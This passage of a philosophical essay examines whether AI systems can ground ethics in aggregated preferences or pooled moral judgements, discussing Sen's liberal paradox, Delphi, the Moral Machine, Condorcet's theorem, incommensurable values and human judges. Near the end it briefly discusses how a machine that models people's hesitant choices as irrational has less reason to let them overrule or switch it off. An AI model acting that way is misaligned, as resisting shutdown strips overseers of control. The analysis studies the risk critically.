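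It is also doubtful whether goodwill justifies every exclusion Harsanyi wants. Suppose a sadist would enjoy watching a film of torture without knowing that actors had staged it. Nobody gets hurt, so goodwill towards him seems to be a reason to let him watch it, yet Harsanyi would give his pleasure no weight. Equal respect perhaps explains the exclusion better, but it also requires much more than filtering preferences. If respect for the Christian forbids us to count the crowd's malice against her, it presumably also forbids us to kill her for entertainment, and then she has a right that doesn't depend on the crowd's motives.

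Rawls starts with the principles that people would choose without knowing their own aims. In his theory, these principles limit which aims give a person any claim on others. Someone who enjoys seeing others deprived of liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, even if it isn't malicious.

The argument does not apply to Hare, because he counts every desire. He gives everyone's desires equal weight on the basis of what he takes to be the logic of moral words. But counting every desire commits him to his conclusion about the Nazi. A preference utilitarian can avoid that conclusion by excluding some preferences, but it is hard to see how she could do so without relying on a further moral standard.

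### "Every time"

Russell seems to want a firmer protection than any of these. In an exchange with *Noema*, reported by Gardels, he considers a person whose deeply held religious belief requires killing you for no other good reason. He says that "we'd say" your right to life trumps that belief "every time", and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have. Shortly before, he defended a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities.

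Adding up preferences can't guarantee that your life is protected "every time". Suppose your death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, and the designers cap the gain to each person who believes you should die at 10. Your life is then safe from 100,000 believers but not from 100,001. Capping the weight of each belief only raises the number of people who must hold it before the total favours your death.

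Giving your life infinite weight would not work either. Any option with even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone would then have an infinitely bad expected value. Sending an ambulance and leaving it in the garage both carry such a risk, so the machine could not rank the two. In a related case, Russell says that people's unhappiness at a broken moral rule counts but is not a consequence "of infinite weight".

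Dworkin's filter would remove the believers' preference, since it is about what happens to you. That protects you from any number of believers, but not from a crowd that only wants a good show. To protect you from the crowd too, the designers could have the machine discard every option that violates someone's right to life and maximise the sum over the rest. This would protect you "every time", and the machine would still use preferences for most of its decisions. But the right would take priority over preferences, and the designers would have to decide what violates it. They might prohibit deliberate killing but allow the small risk that comes with driving an ambulance.

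Russell's remark was a brief one in a letter, and he qualified it with "by and large", so we shouldn't treat it as a worked-out theory, but most people would agree with it. A trump card wins because of its suit, however high the other cards are. Adding compares only amounts, so it cannot let one kind of consideration win regardless of how much is on the other side.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can conflict with preferences even when nobody adds the preferences up. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that rights can conflict even with unanimous preferences, which is surprising because giving people what they all prefer seems uncontroversial. Sen and Williams describe a man, A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a woman, B, should not read it.

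The paradox arises if there is only one copy and B would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of A having to read it. A's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that B reads it. B's first choice is that A reads it, her second is that she reads it herself, and her last is that nobody does.

Suppose each of them has one small right. A may decide whether he reads the book if B isn't going to, and B may decide whether she reads it if A isn't going to. A would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so his right places "nobody reads it" above "A reads it". B would rather read it than have nobody read it, so her right places "B reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both of them prefer "A reads it" to "B reads it". The ranking is circular, and whichever outcome we choose, either someone's right or their unanimous preference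 counts against it. Sen proved that no rule that respects unanimity and gives even two people one small right each can avoid such circles for every possible set of preferences.

A utilitarian would decide who, if anyone, should read the book by adding up the gains and losses to both people. Suppose A loses 4 units if he reads it and 10 if B does, while B gains 6 units if he reads it himself and 10 if A does.

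| Outcome | A | B | Total | Total without external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads it | −4 | +10 | +6 | −4 |
| B reads it | −10 | +6 | −4 | +6 |

The ordinary sum gives the book to A, who doesn't want to read it, rather than to B, who does. Dworkin's filter gives it to B, as most liberals would. But this overrides a preference that A and B share, so anyone who accepts it must reject the rule that unanimous preferences always prevail. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a version of that rule. Defenders of the theorem would have to limit the rule to preferences about each person's own life, or deny that A and B have these rights.

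Sen and Williams mention other solutions. The economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring some of A's unhappiness about what B reads, arguing that A could simply decide not to be unhappy about it. Peter Hammond would revise the values in the sum to take account of rights, but grants that the result may "bear little relation to individual preferences". Sen and Williams think that if rights are valuable, or if they affect how much a preference should count, we may have to give up the rule of unanimity.

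A and B could try to solve the problem themselves by agreeing that A will read the book and B will not, which both prefer to B reading it. People can waive their rights, so this would wrong nobody. But A would be tempted to stop reading when B wasn't watching, so somebody would have to supervise him. In any case, a machine can't infer from their rankings alone that they have made this agreement. If it gives A the book and hides it from B because both prefer that outcome, it treats a shared preference as consent, which neither of them has given.

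## Whether pooling moral judgements would do better

A Roman spectator might look forward to the lions and still admit that releasing them is wrong. An account of ethics built from data could therefore combine people's moral judgements instead of their preferences. This would be an improvement, because people can condemn what they themselves want, and the crowd's enjoyment would no longer count in favour of the killing, however many people shared it. But the crowd may still judge wrongly, and someone still has to combine the judgements.

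### A vote on who dies

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas. In one dilemma, the choice was between pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, and passengers, including an elderly man and a girl. The groups varied in size, location (in the car or on the road) and mix of 20 character types, such as male athletes and pregnant women. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the survey, reported in *Nature* in 2018 that visitors mostly chose to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

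According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has said that the survey's purpose was purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors helped turn its data into a system for making decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues argued that because philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, a car could act on society's opinions instead. They intended this only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what to do.

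Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. For each person, they estimated a set of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls who die. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. They averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights, and the car picks the outcome that scores highest on the averaged weights. They proved that, within their model, the Borda rule and most other familiar voting rules would accept this winner. There seems to be no need to choose among these rules, but only because the averaging has already replaced the voters with a single imaginary voter whose choices vary at random.

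In tests, the imaginary voter's choice matched a vote among models of the individual voters in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The averaging therefore loses little accuracy, but these figures don't measure how often the system agrees with the real people, which Noothigattu and colleagues had no way to check, or how often its choice is right. The individual models may also be rough. In a simulation with 20 invented voters, the system found the correct winner 84.3% of the time when each voter supplied 30 comparisons, and the real visitors each supplied about half that many.

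Averaging can also enforce a distinction that most people reject. Suppose 60% of visitors give no weight to sex and 40% prefer to spare women. The average weight then slightly favours women, so the car will always spare the women when two groups are otherwise alike. The 60% may believe strongly that sex should not decide who lives, but the system records their belief as a weight of zero, so the other 40% decide. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should count at all, which no average of the weights can answer.

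### Delphi

A second project covered everyday life. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgements, for instance that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column, and crowdworkers supplied most of the judgements. When a user typed in a situation, Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

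The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's verdicts on new situations matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. Two now-dated general-purpose models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, matched them 60.2% and 79.5% of the time without examples to follow. Delphi also made mistakes that almost no person would make. It returned "okay" for practising the drums at 12:15 but "rude" for 12:30, and "okay" for performing genocide "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* adds that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion.

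Better technology could probably correct errors like these, but it is less clear what to do about prejudices that a program learns accurately from the people who trained it. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they were about the poor, the homeless or people from places such as North Korea. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%, so some of the original rejections may have described the world as it is. They then collected new judgements on about 78,000 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. After retraining, Delphi rejected 0.7% of the statements with the first wording and 0.1% with the second.

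In this test, the researchers counted every disagreement with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an error. In the earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this standard excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They were surely right to exclude those opinions, but they did not decide this by pooling judgements. If majority opinion determined what is right, a majority that denied homeless people a right could not be biased against them.

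### Oxen and marbles

One of the two main objections to Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) was that its makers, Jiang and colleagues, called it descriptive although it tells people what they ought to do. They replied that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and that Delphi's verdicts can be read the same way.

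This reply is partly fair, because predicting a judgement is different from making it. But a survey reports whose opinions it collected and how many people held them, whereas Delphi returns "It's wrong" without either detail. The researchers also used Delphi to steer another program towards more moral stories, by selecting the sentences that Delphi judged best. Anyone who uses the predictions this way is treating them as a standard, whatever Delphi's makers call them. Jiang and colleagues do say that Delphi should not be a moral authority or a source of advice for people.

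The second objection was that averaging suits some questions and not others. In 1907 Francis Galton described a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality this way, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can verify. Jiang and colleagues compare moral judgements to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that if there are objective moral truths, the average of many judgements may approach them, but they take no position on whether such truths exist.

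A question can have an answer that nobody can check, so the lack of a weighing scale for morality does not prove Talat and colleagues' point. Their example of prejudice against Roma people is more persuasive. They say that most people in parts of Europe hold this prejudice, and that discrimination against Roma is still unethical. Averaging guesses of the ox's weight works because some are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel out, but people who share a prejudice err in the same direction, so averaging their judgements preserves the error.

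### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best argument for pooling judgements comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge. With 101 judges the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as more judges are added.

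By the same arithmetic, pooling makes judgements less accurate when the judges are usually wrong. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and with 101 such judges the figure falls to about 2%.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's original theorem: there are two options, one of them correct, and the judges are equally competent, better than chance and independent of one another. The theorem therefore cannot support the view that a majority's verdict makes an act right. If the verdict made the act right, the majority would be right by definition, and it would make no sense to say that a judge is right 60% of the time. Anyone who appeals to the theorem must treat moral judgements as evidence of something the vote does not determine.

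Many people are probably competent judges of everyday matters, such as whether it is wrong to steal from a friend, but the same people may do much worse on other questions. Talat and colleagues mention slavery, which many nineteenth-century Americans defended. We can check people's guesses about an ox's weight by weighing the ox, but to check their moral judgements we need to know some of the right answers already, or at least have a view about what makes someone a good judge. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, argues that without further evidence of voters' competence we should expect large majorities to be unreliable. One remedy in the paper is to give extra weight to voters who form their beliefs more rationally, but for moral questions, choosing those weights would itself require a judgement about who reasons well.

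Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's design to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in people's moral judgements. Rawls wanted to use only the considered judgements of competent judges, meaning people who are reasonable, well informed and sympathetic to the interests at stake. Delphi's makers did not select their crowdworkers for these qualities.

Independence requires that, whatever the right answer is, one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. People who have talked to each other can still meet this condition, but independence is easier to lose than one might expect. Theorists model a shared influence, such as a newspaper or a religion, as an opinion leader whom each voter follows some of the time.

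Suppose a million people are each right 60% of the time when they think for themselves. An opinion leader is also right 60% of the time, and each person follows the leader a fifth of the time, at random. When the leader is wrong, a person can be right only by thinking independently and judging correctly, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is just under half, so the majority will almost certainly be wrong. When the leader is right, the probability is 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, and the majority will almost certainly be right. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, no more often than one person alone. Karge shows that the correlation between two people's judgements in a model like this is the square of the probability of following the leader, here 0.2² = 0.04, which a researcher could easily overlook.

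Moral annotators share far more than this. According to Jiang and colleagues, Delphi's training judgements came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. If one annotator clicks the wrong button or misreads a sentence, the others are no more likely to do the same, so pooling will remove most such slips. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on this when they say that much of the noise from careless visitors cancels out. But pooling will not remove a mistaken conviction if all the annotators learned it from the same culture, and adding more annotators from that culture would only make the result look more certain.

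### A verdict that nobody can explain

Competent and independent judges can reach a majority verdict even when no ground for it has majority support. Suppose Anna complains that Ben promised to repay her by Friday and didn't. Three judges consider whether he made the promise and whether he failed to pay on time, and they agree that both must be true for him to have broken a promise.

| | Did he promise? | Did he fail to pay on time? | Did he break a promise? |
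|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent but the majority is not, which legal theorists call the doctrinal paradox. If the court votes only on the last question, it will dismiss Anna's complaint, and she can reasonably ask why. The court can't tell her that Ben made no promise, because most of the judges think he did. It also can't tell her that he paid on time, because most of them think he didn't. The second and third judges could each give her a reason, but each thinks the other's reason is false.

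The court could instead vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from the answers. It could then give reasons for its decision, but it would find against Ben even though two of the three judges think he did nothing wrong. Courts can use either method, and the choice decides the case. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method that treats all judges alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these, whatever the judges believe.

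Delphi learned from verdicts on whole situations, so its training resembles a vote on the last question alone. Machidon and colleagues found that people who agree on a verdict often give different grounds for it, so pooled verdicts may fairly often lack shared grounds. This matters because the fourth test of an account of ethics requires reasons that one can offer to the people an act affects. Talat and colleagues object that Delphi blends the judgements of crowdworkers, who can each defend their own, into a moral common sense that no individual holds or answers for.

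Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgements cannot yield a coherent moral system. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers always begin with conflicting intuitions. Using the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, philosophers revise particular judgements and general principles in the light of each other until the two fit together. This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement makes the task impossible. But philosophers have a reason for giving up an intuition, whereas averaging gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies as these methods require.

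Delphi's researchers have since tried to add principles. Their 2025 paper describes a hybrid system that divides a situation into parts and collects Delphi's judgement of each. It adds judgements based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and then searches for the overall judgement that best resolves the conflicts. It judges "mass genocide for greater good" negatively. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on deliberately difficult situations and 2.0% worse on the crowdworkers' ordinary judgements. Users can also trace how it reached a judgement, which makes the judgement easier to challenge. But the rules came from Gert and the researchers chose to include them, so some of the hybrid's authority comes from outside the pooled judgements.

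### Whose judgements, and how

Some designers favour pooling judgements because they would rather not impose their own morality. Jiang and colleagues give this as one reason for learning from examples instead of rules, though they admit that complete neutrality may be impossible. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum argues that society has no single ethical view for a machine to find. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot leave these decisions to society's judgement, because they cannot tell what that judgement is until they have made the decisions.

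The projects so far have answered the first question very differently. The Moral Machine counted anyone who visited the website. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a kidney donation project that asked 289 online workers which types of patient should have priority. A third project used a similar voting system to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh. Its voters were a few dozen people involved in the work, including donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations. Some made up to 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The Pittsburgh voters knew far more about the problem than visitors to a website, which is a good reason to ask them. But the people who eat the food seem to have had a say only through the recipient organisations. Future generations and animals cannot vote in any such project, and whether someone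 should vote on their behalf is a moral question.

Measurement raises similar difficulties. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read about them. A designer has to decide which response better represents what those people think is right. Some of Delphi's data may not be about right and wrong. Delphi returned "bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Visitors to the Moral Machine said which outcome they preferred the car to choose, and their answers could express either a moral judgement or a wish about which car to ride in.

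The method of combining views can also give some people more influence than others without anyone intending it. Suppose two voters in Noothigattu and colleagues' system would each choose outcome A over outcome B 58% of the time, while a third would choose B 84% of the time. A majority vote would choose A by two to one. The system averages the strength of their preferences and chooses B, because the third voter is more consistent. Giving consistent voters more influence might be sensible if their consistency came from careful thought, but fanatics are also more consistent than people who can see both sides.

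## Values without a common scale, and who should decide

Someone who sees both sides of a question may still be undecided after she has thought it through. A designer who fits a score to her answers will treat her hesitation as a weak preference or as noise. Value pluralists think she may hesitate because there are many distinct goods and no common scale ranks every combination of them.

Tasioulas is a pluralist about both questions he considers central to ethics. He lists achievement, understanding, friendship and play among the elements of a good life, and justice, fairness, charity and the common good among the components of morality. He doubts that any single concept could replace these lists. Human rights could not, for instance, because AI also affects the environment, and because mercy and solidarity matter even though nobody has a right to them.

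Tasioulas thinks these goods are often incommensurable. This goes further than pluralism, since a pluralist could think that the goods exchange at fixed rates, as currencies do. He writes that teaching may be a better career for him than surgery, but he sees no reason to assume one career is best. There may instead be several, none worse than the others. For someone with different talents, these could include both teaching and surgery.

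### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that Clara has spent a month with a teacher and a month with a surgeon, would be good at either job, and judges that neither career would be better for her. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang sets out an argument against that conclusion, versions of which go back at least to the 1970s. Suppose a school now offers Clara slightly more money:

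1. Teaching is neither better nor worse for Clara than surgery.
2. The better-paid teaching job is better for her than the original one.
3. The better-paid teaching job is not better for her than surgery.
4. If teaching and surgery were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. Therefore teaching and surgery are not equally good.

If two parcels weigh the same, sticking a stamp on one makes it heavier than the other. But a small raise in one of Clara's possible careers does not make it better than the other, so the two careers were not equally good in the way the parcels were equally heavy.

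So no utility function u, which gives each career a single number, can represent Clara's judgements. She thinks neither the ordinary teaching job (T) nor surgery (S) is better, so u(T) must equal u(S). She thinks the better-paid teaching job (T⁺) is better than T, so u(T⁺) must be greater than u(T), and therefore greater than u(S). But that would make the better-paid job better than surgery, which Clara denies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem excludes such people by assuming completeness, the condition that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

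Chang calls careers like these "on a par", because she thinks people can compare them even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She keeps "incommensurable" for things that can't be measured in a common unit, and points out that people can often still rank them. A lifetime's achievement, for example, is worth more than an apple pie. Many philosophers, however, call Clara's careers incommensurable.

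A defender of completeness may object that Clara could lose out through her own choices. She might swap the better-paid teaching job for surgery, and later swap surgery for the ordinary teaching job, each time considering the new job no worse than the one she leaves. She would then have given up the raise for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives several answers, including that a person who keeps switching careers has misunderstood careers, which reward commitment. Clara can also protect herself by refusing to take any job that is worse than one she has already given up.

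### Whether Clara is merely unsure

Perhaps one career is better for Clara, but she can't tell which because she can't foresee thirty years of either. If so, she could find out from a machine that predicted her life well enough. Russell wants his machine to reduce this kind of uncertainty.

Chang answers with an example in which the chooser has little left to learn about the options. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement seems too small to judge reliably, she suggests adding a second dollop and some cinnamon. This isn't a proof, because people can be wrong even about their own pleasures, but it is hard to say what fact the taster is missing.

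Some philosophers reject the argument outright. Donald Regan held that of any two things described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, defend a similar principle for all comparative expressions in ordinary language. They think many supposed counterexamples depend on carelessness about vague words, but they say that most philosophers who have considered the principle seem to reject it. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to the arguments by Dorr and colleagues that assume anything good is better than anything not good.

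The appeal to vagueness is the more serious challenge. In an imagined series of teaching jobs, each paid a little more than the last, the worst paid is clearly worse for Clara than surgery and the best paid is clearly better. According to John Broome, for some jobs in between, it is neither true nor false that they are better than surgery, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man is bald. Espinoza concludes in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

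Chang grants that the argument, taken alone, is compatible with vagueness. But she adds that we can settle a vague case by stipulation. A casting director who needs a bald actor and finds a borderline one can decide that he counts, and there is nothing more to ask. If Clara stipulated that surgery counts as "better", she would still face her original question of what to do with her life.

Designers may not need to resolve this dispute. If Clara is only ignorant, there is a correct utility function and better prediction may identify it. If "better" is vague here, or the careers are incommensurable, several utility functions fit her equally well and no further fact about her makes one of them correct.

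### Keeping several scores

Engineers do not have to use a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that can leave some options unranked against each other, such as a separate score for each value, a range of utilities for each option, or a ranking that covers only some pairs. Amartya Sen likewise distinguished choosing an option at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats. A machine could help Clara in the second way by ruling out a surgical post with worse pay and longer hours than another, while leaving the remaining jobs unranked.

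Suppose Clara cares about free time and technical challenge. Teaching scores 8 for free time and 4 for challenge, and surgery scores 4 and 8. She thinks free time could reasonably get anything from 40% to 60% of the weight. A small raise adds 0.2 to teaching's weighted score, whatever the weights.

| Weight on free time | Teaching | Better-paid teaching | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
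| 60% | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Surgery scores higher at one end of the range and teaching at the other, with or without the raise. A raise worth 1 point would make teaching score higher across the whole range. Using a range of weights reproduces Clara's judgements, which no single pair of weights could do.

Fixed weights can also rule out a reasonable compromise. A third job that scored 5.5 on both values would beat surgery on free time and teaching on challenge, so someone who wanted a balanced life might sensibly choose it. But a weighted sum would never select it, because at any weights either teaching or surgery scores at least 6. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes this limitation, and adds that a weighted sum lets enough helpfulness make up for a severe breach of safety.

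One remedy is to let users set the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) covers methods for training one language model to adapt its answers to the weights each user chooses, for example between two conflicting objectives. This respects differences between users, but it requires a precise figure from Clara, who has only a range.

Spizzirri objects that methods with several objectives only postpone weighing them against each other. When the machine acts, it must apply some implicit weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. This is right, but people have to act too, and postponing the weighing can be useful if it leaves the decision to someone with a better claim to make it. A closer look at the options sometimes removes the conflict. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers an agent torn between compassion and honesty, and shows that refining its view of the options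 can reveal one that does better on both. A doctor might find a way of giving bad news that is both kinder and franker than the ones she had in mind, although such an option may not exist.

Annotators usually have no way to say that two answers are incommensurable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently the next time. This could explain some of the inconsistency that researchers find in human ratings. It also matters for Russell's plan for keeping machines under control, because a machine that is confident of what people want and models them as irrational has less reason to let them overrule it. A designer who mistakes hard choices for errors may therefore make the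 machine less likely to let people switch it off.

Benavoli and colleagues propose that machines work with incomplete preferences and give an instruction to shut down priority over any task, however valuable. Such a rule suits the off switch but would not help Clara, who gives neither free time nor technical challenge priority over the other.

### Many people and many goods

Russell thinks his approach already accommodates plural values. In the exchange that Gardels reports, Russell says that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values" that Gardels had called for. Its choices will reflect supposedly communitarian values when they affect only Chinese people, and supposedly individualist values when they affect only Americans.

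This answers people who fear that engineers will impose one way of life on everybody. The machine could build a concert hall in one town and a stadium in another without deciding whether music is better than football. But this answer concerns differences between people, and the pluralism in Clara's case lies within one life. If she were the only person on earth, the sum would contain a single term, and the machine would still need a figure for how much free time is worth in units of technical challenge. Conversely, one person might care only about music and another only about football, and neither would have to weigh one value against another as Clara does.

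Russell could reply that Clara's utility function covers complete futures and so takes account of every good she cares about. A utility function can include any number of goods, but it must fix how much of one makes up for a loss of another. He could also say that the machine should remain uncertain about her function. That would make it suitably cautious, but it would still treat her choice as having a hidden answer and might keep asking her questions to find it.

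### Recognising a hard choice

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that an AI agent built to optimise can neither recognise that options are incommensurable nor settle the choice between them, as opposed to just picking one.

A machine that adds up weighted scores always finds a best option or a tie. Wang's example is a self-driving car, whose planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score and picks the path with the best score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and he says nobody claims the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

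A machine that keeps the scores separate also fails to identify hard choices. It retains every option that no other beats on all counts, even when choosing between the retained options is easy. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both remain, because the cake does better on taste. A designer can't find hard choices by looking for options to which the system gives equal probabilities either, because a 50–50 split could mean that the options are equally good or that the system lacks information.

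Wang suggests giving the agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models favour different options. The table of Clara's careers works this way. Wang presents the idea as a philosophical sketch and has not tested it. It also depends on someone deciding which weights are reasonable. If the range for free time ran from 55% to 60%, teaching would score highest throughout the range and the agent would treat the choice as easy.

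Wang argues that a chatbot asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is role-playing a decision-maker, since it has no interest of its own in seafood or architecture. He thinks a model could in theory learn to label the choices people find hard, but that this is impractical because few people distinguish incommensurability from indifference. That seems too pessimistic. A chatbot could ask Clara whether a small raise would decide her choice, and she could answer without knowing the concept of incommensurability. If she said no, the options would not be equal for her, though she might be unsure rather than facing a truly hard choice. In either case the chatbot would have a good reason not to pick a winner.

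### Settling it or only picking

In Wang's sense, a person settles a hard choice only by coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Tossing a coin would have given the student a course of action but no preference. By deliberating, he could make himself into someone for whom one of the two mattered more.

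Chang describes something similar as commitment. By committing herself to philosophy, a person gives herself a new reason to be a philosopher. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that a machine can predict how someone would commit but cannot commit for her. For example, if Clara would come to prefer whichever career she committed to, a perfect prediction would be that she will be glad to have chosen teaching if she becomes a teacher and surgery if she becomes a surgeon, which would not help her decide.

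Wang thinks machines cannot yet settle hard choices because they cannot revise their own goals as freely as people do. Programs that adjust their own rewards still follow rules that people wrote for human purposes. He adds that giving machines this freedom would be risky, since an agent that can rearrange its priorities may arrive at ones nobody wanted. His first argument depends on present technology and may not last. But even a machine that could deliberate as well as Sartre's student would be committing itself rather than Clara, who would have to live with the choice and get up at five to operate.

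Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who tell their child which career to follow, whom to marry and where to live. She grants in a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), that these need not be bad choices, but objects that the child becomes the person her parents wanted. She therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them back.

AI systems cannot hand every hard choice back to people. Wang notes that a car that did this to its driver would be dangerous. Picking at random is also often harmless. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, denies that the relation between the options in a hard choice ever makes it permissible to toss a coin. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and his view is more plausible for choices of that kind. For a liver transplant policy, he describes a better division of labour, in which researchers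 simulated hundreds of ways of sharing organs between regions, discarded those that did worse on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

### Cancer, sentencing and bail

Tasioulas thinks that incommensurability is one reason to leave decisions to people, who express and develop their characters by choosing among reasonable options. He thinks there can also be a reason to leave a decision to people when the question has a single correct answer. Patients mostly want the most accurate cancer diagnosis and care little whether it comes from a doctor or a machine, but criminal sentencing seems different. Tasioulas thinks that sentencing by a robot judge, even one less biased than a human, would lack something important, because the rule of law involves reciprocity among fellow citizens. A human judge shares in human solidarity and can be held accountable for sending someone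 to prison.

The contrast between diagnosis and sentencing is partly persuasive. A biopsy can show that a diagnosis of a tumour was wrong. When a court sentences someone, one part of a community acts against one of its members in everyone's name, so it matters who decides and whether they can answer for it. But a defendant who expects a prejudiced judge might reasonably give up some reciprocity for a fairer hearing, and Tasioulas does not say how much bias would outweigh it.

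Tasioulas's criticism of bail algorithms is easier to accept. He says that *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, treats bail as basically a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. He objects that a court should also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of absconding. One is accused of shoplifting and has three small children, and the other is accused of a serious assault and lives alone. An algorithm that considers only this risk will treat them alike, even if its predictions are perfect, though there are good reasons not to. The objection is to using one measure, so it would not apply to a machine that considered all these factors.

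### Whether judges should agree

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue against leaving so much to individual judges. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgement. Suppose two men with the same record commit the same burglary, and one judge sentences the first to two years while another sentences the second to five. The second man loses three more years because he had a different judge, whereas an algorithm would give both men the same sentence. On this view, the variation is unjust in itself, even if the average sentence is exactly right, because courts ought to treat like cases alike.

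Tasioulas replies that some of what looks like noise may be acceptable variation. If mercy, deterrence and desert have no common scale, sentences of two years and five years might both be reasonable, and neither judge would necessarily be mistaken.

This is a better defence of the judges than of the difference between their sentences. When Clara chooses surgery and her equally gifted friend chooses teaching, nobody has a complaint, because each lives with her own choice, whereas the burglar has to live with the judge's. Telling him that five years was within the reasonable range does not explain why he should serve three years more than the other man. Where several rules are reasonable, there can still be a strong reason for everyone to follow the same one, as with driving on the left.

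Courts could become more consistent without using a machine, though. A legislature could narrow the range of sentences, or three judges could sit together. Consistent decisions can also be unjust, since an algorithm that learned a prejudice would apply it consistently to everyone. And judges cannot tell which cases are alike without deciding which differences matter, as the two bail cases show. Tasioulas accepts that courts must balance consistency against the judge's freedom, and says there may be no single best way to do so.

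### Adding human judges to the sum

A preferentist may think she can accommodate all of this by counting preferences about procedures as well as outcomes. Russell's preferences concern complete futures, so people can prefer a future in which a human judge passes sentence to one in which a machine passes the same sentence. An AI that optimises preferences can add that preference to the sum, along with preferences for taking part in elections or finding one's own career.

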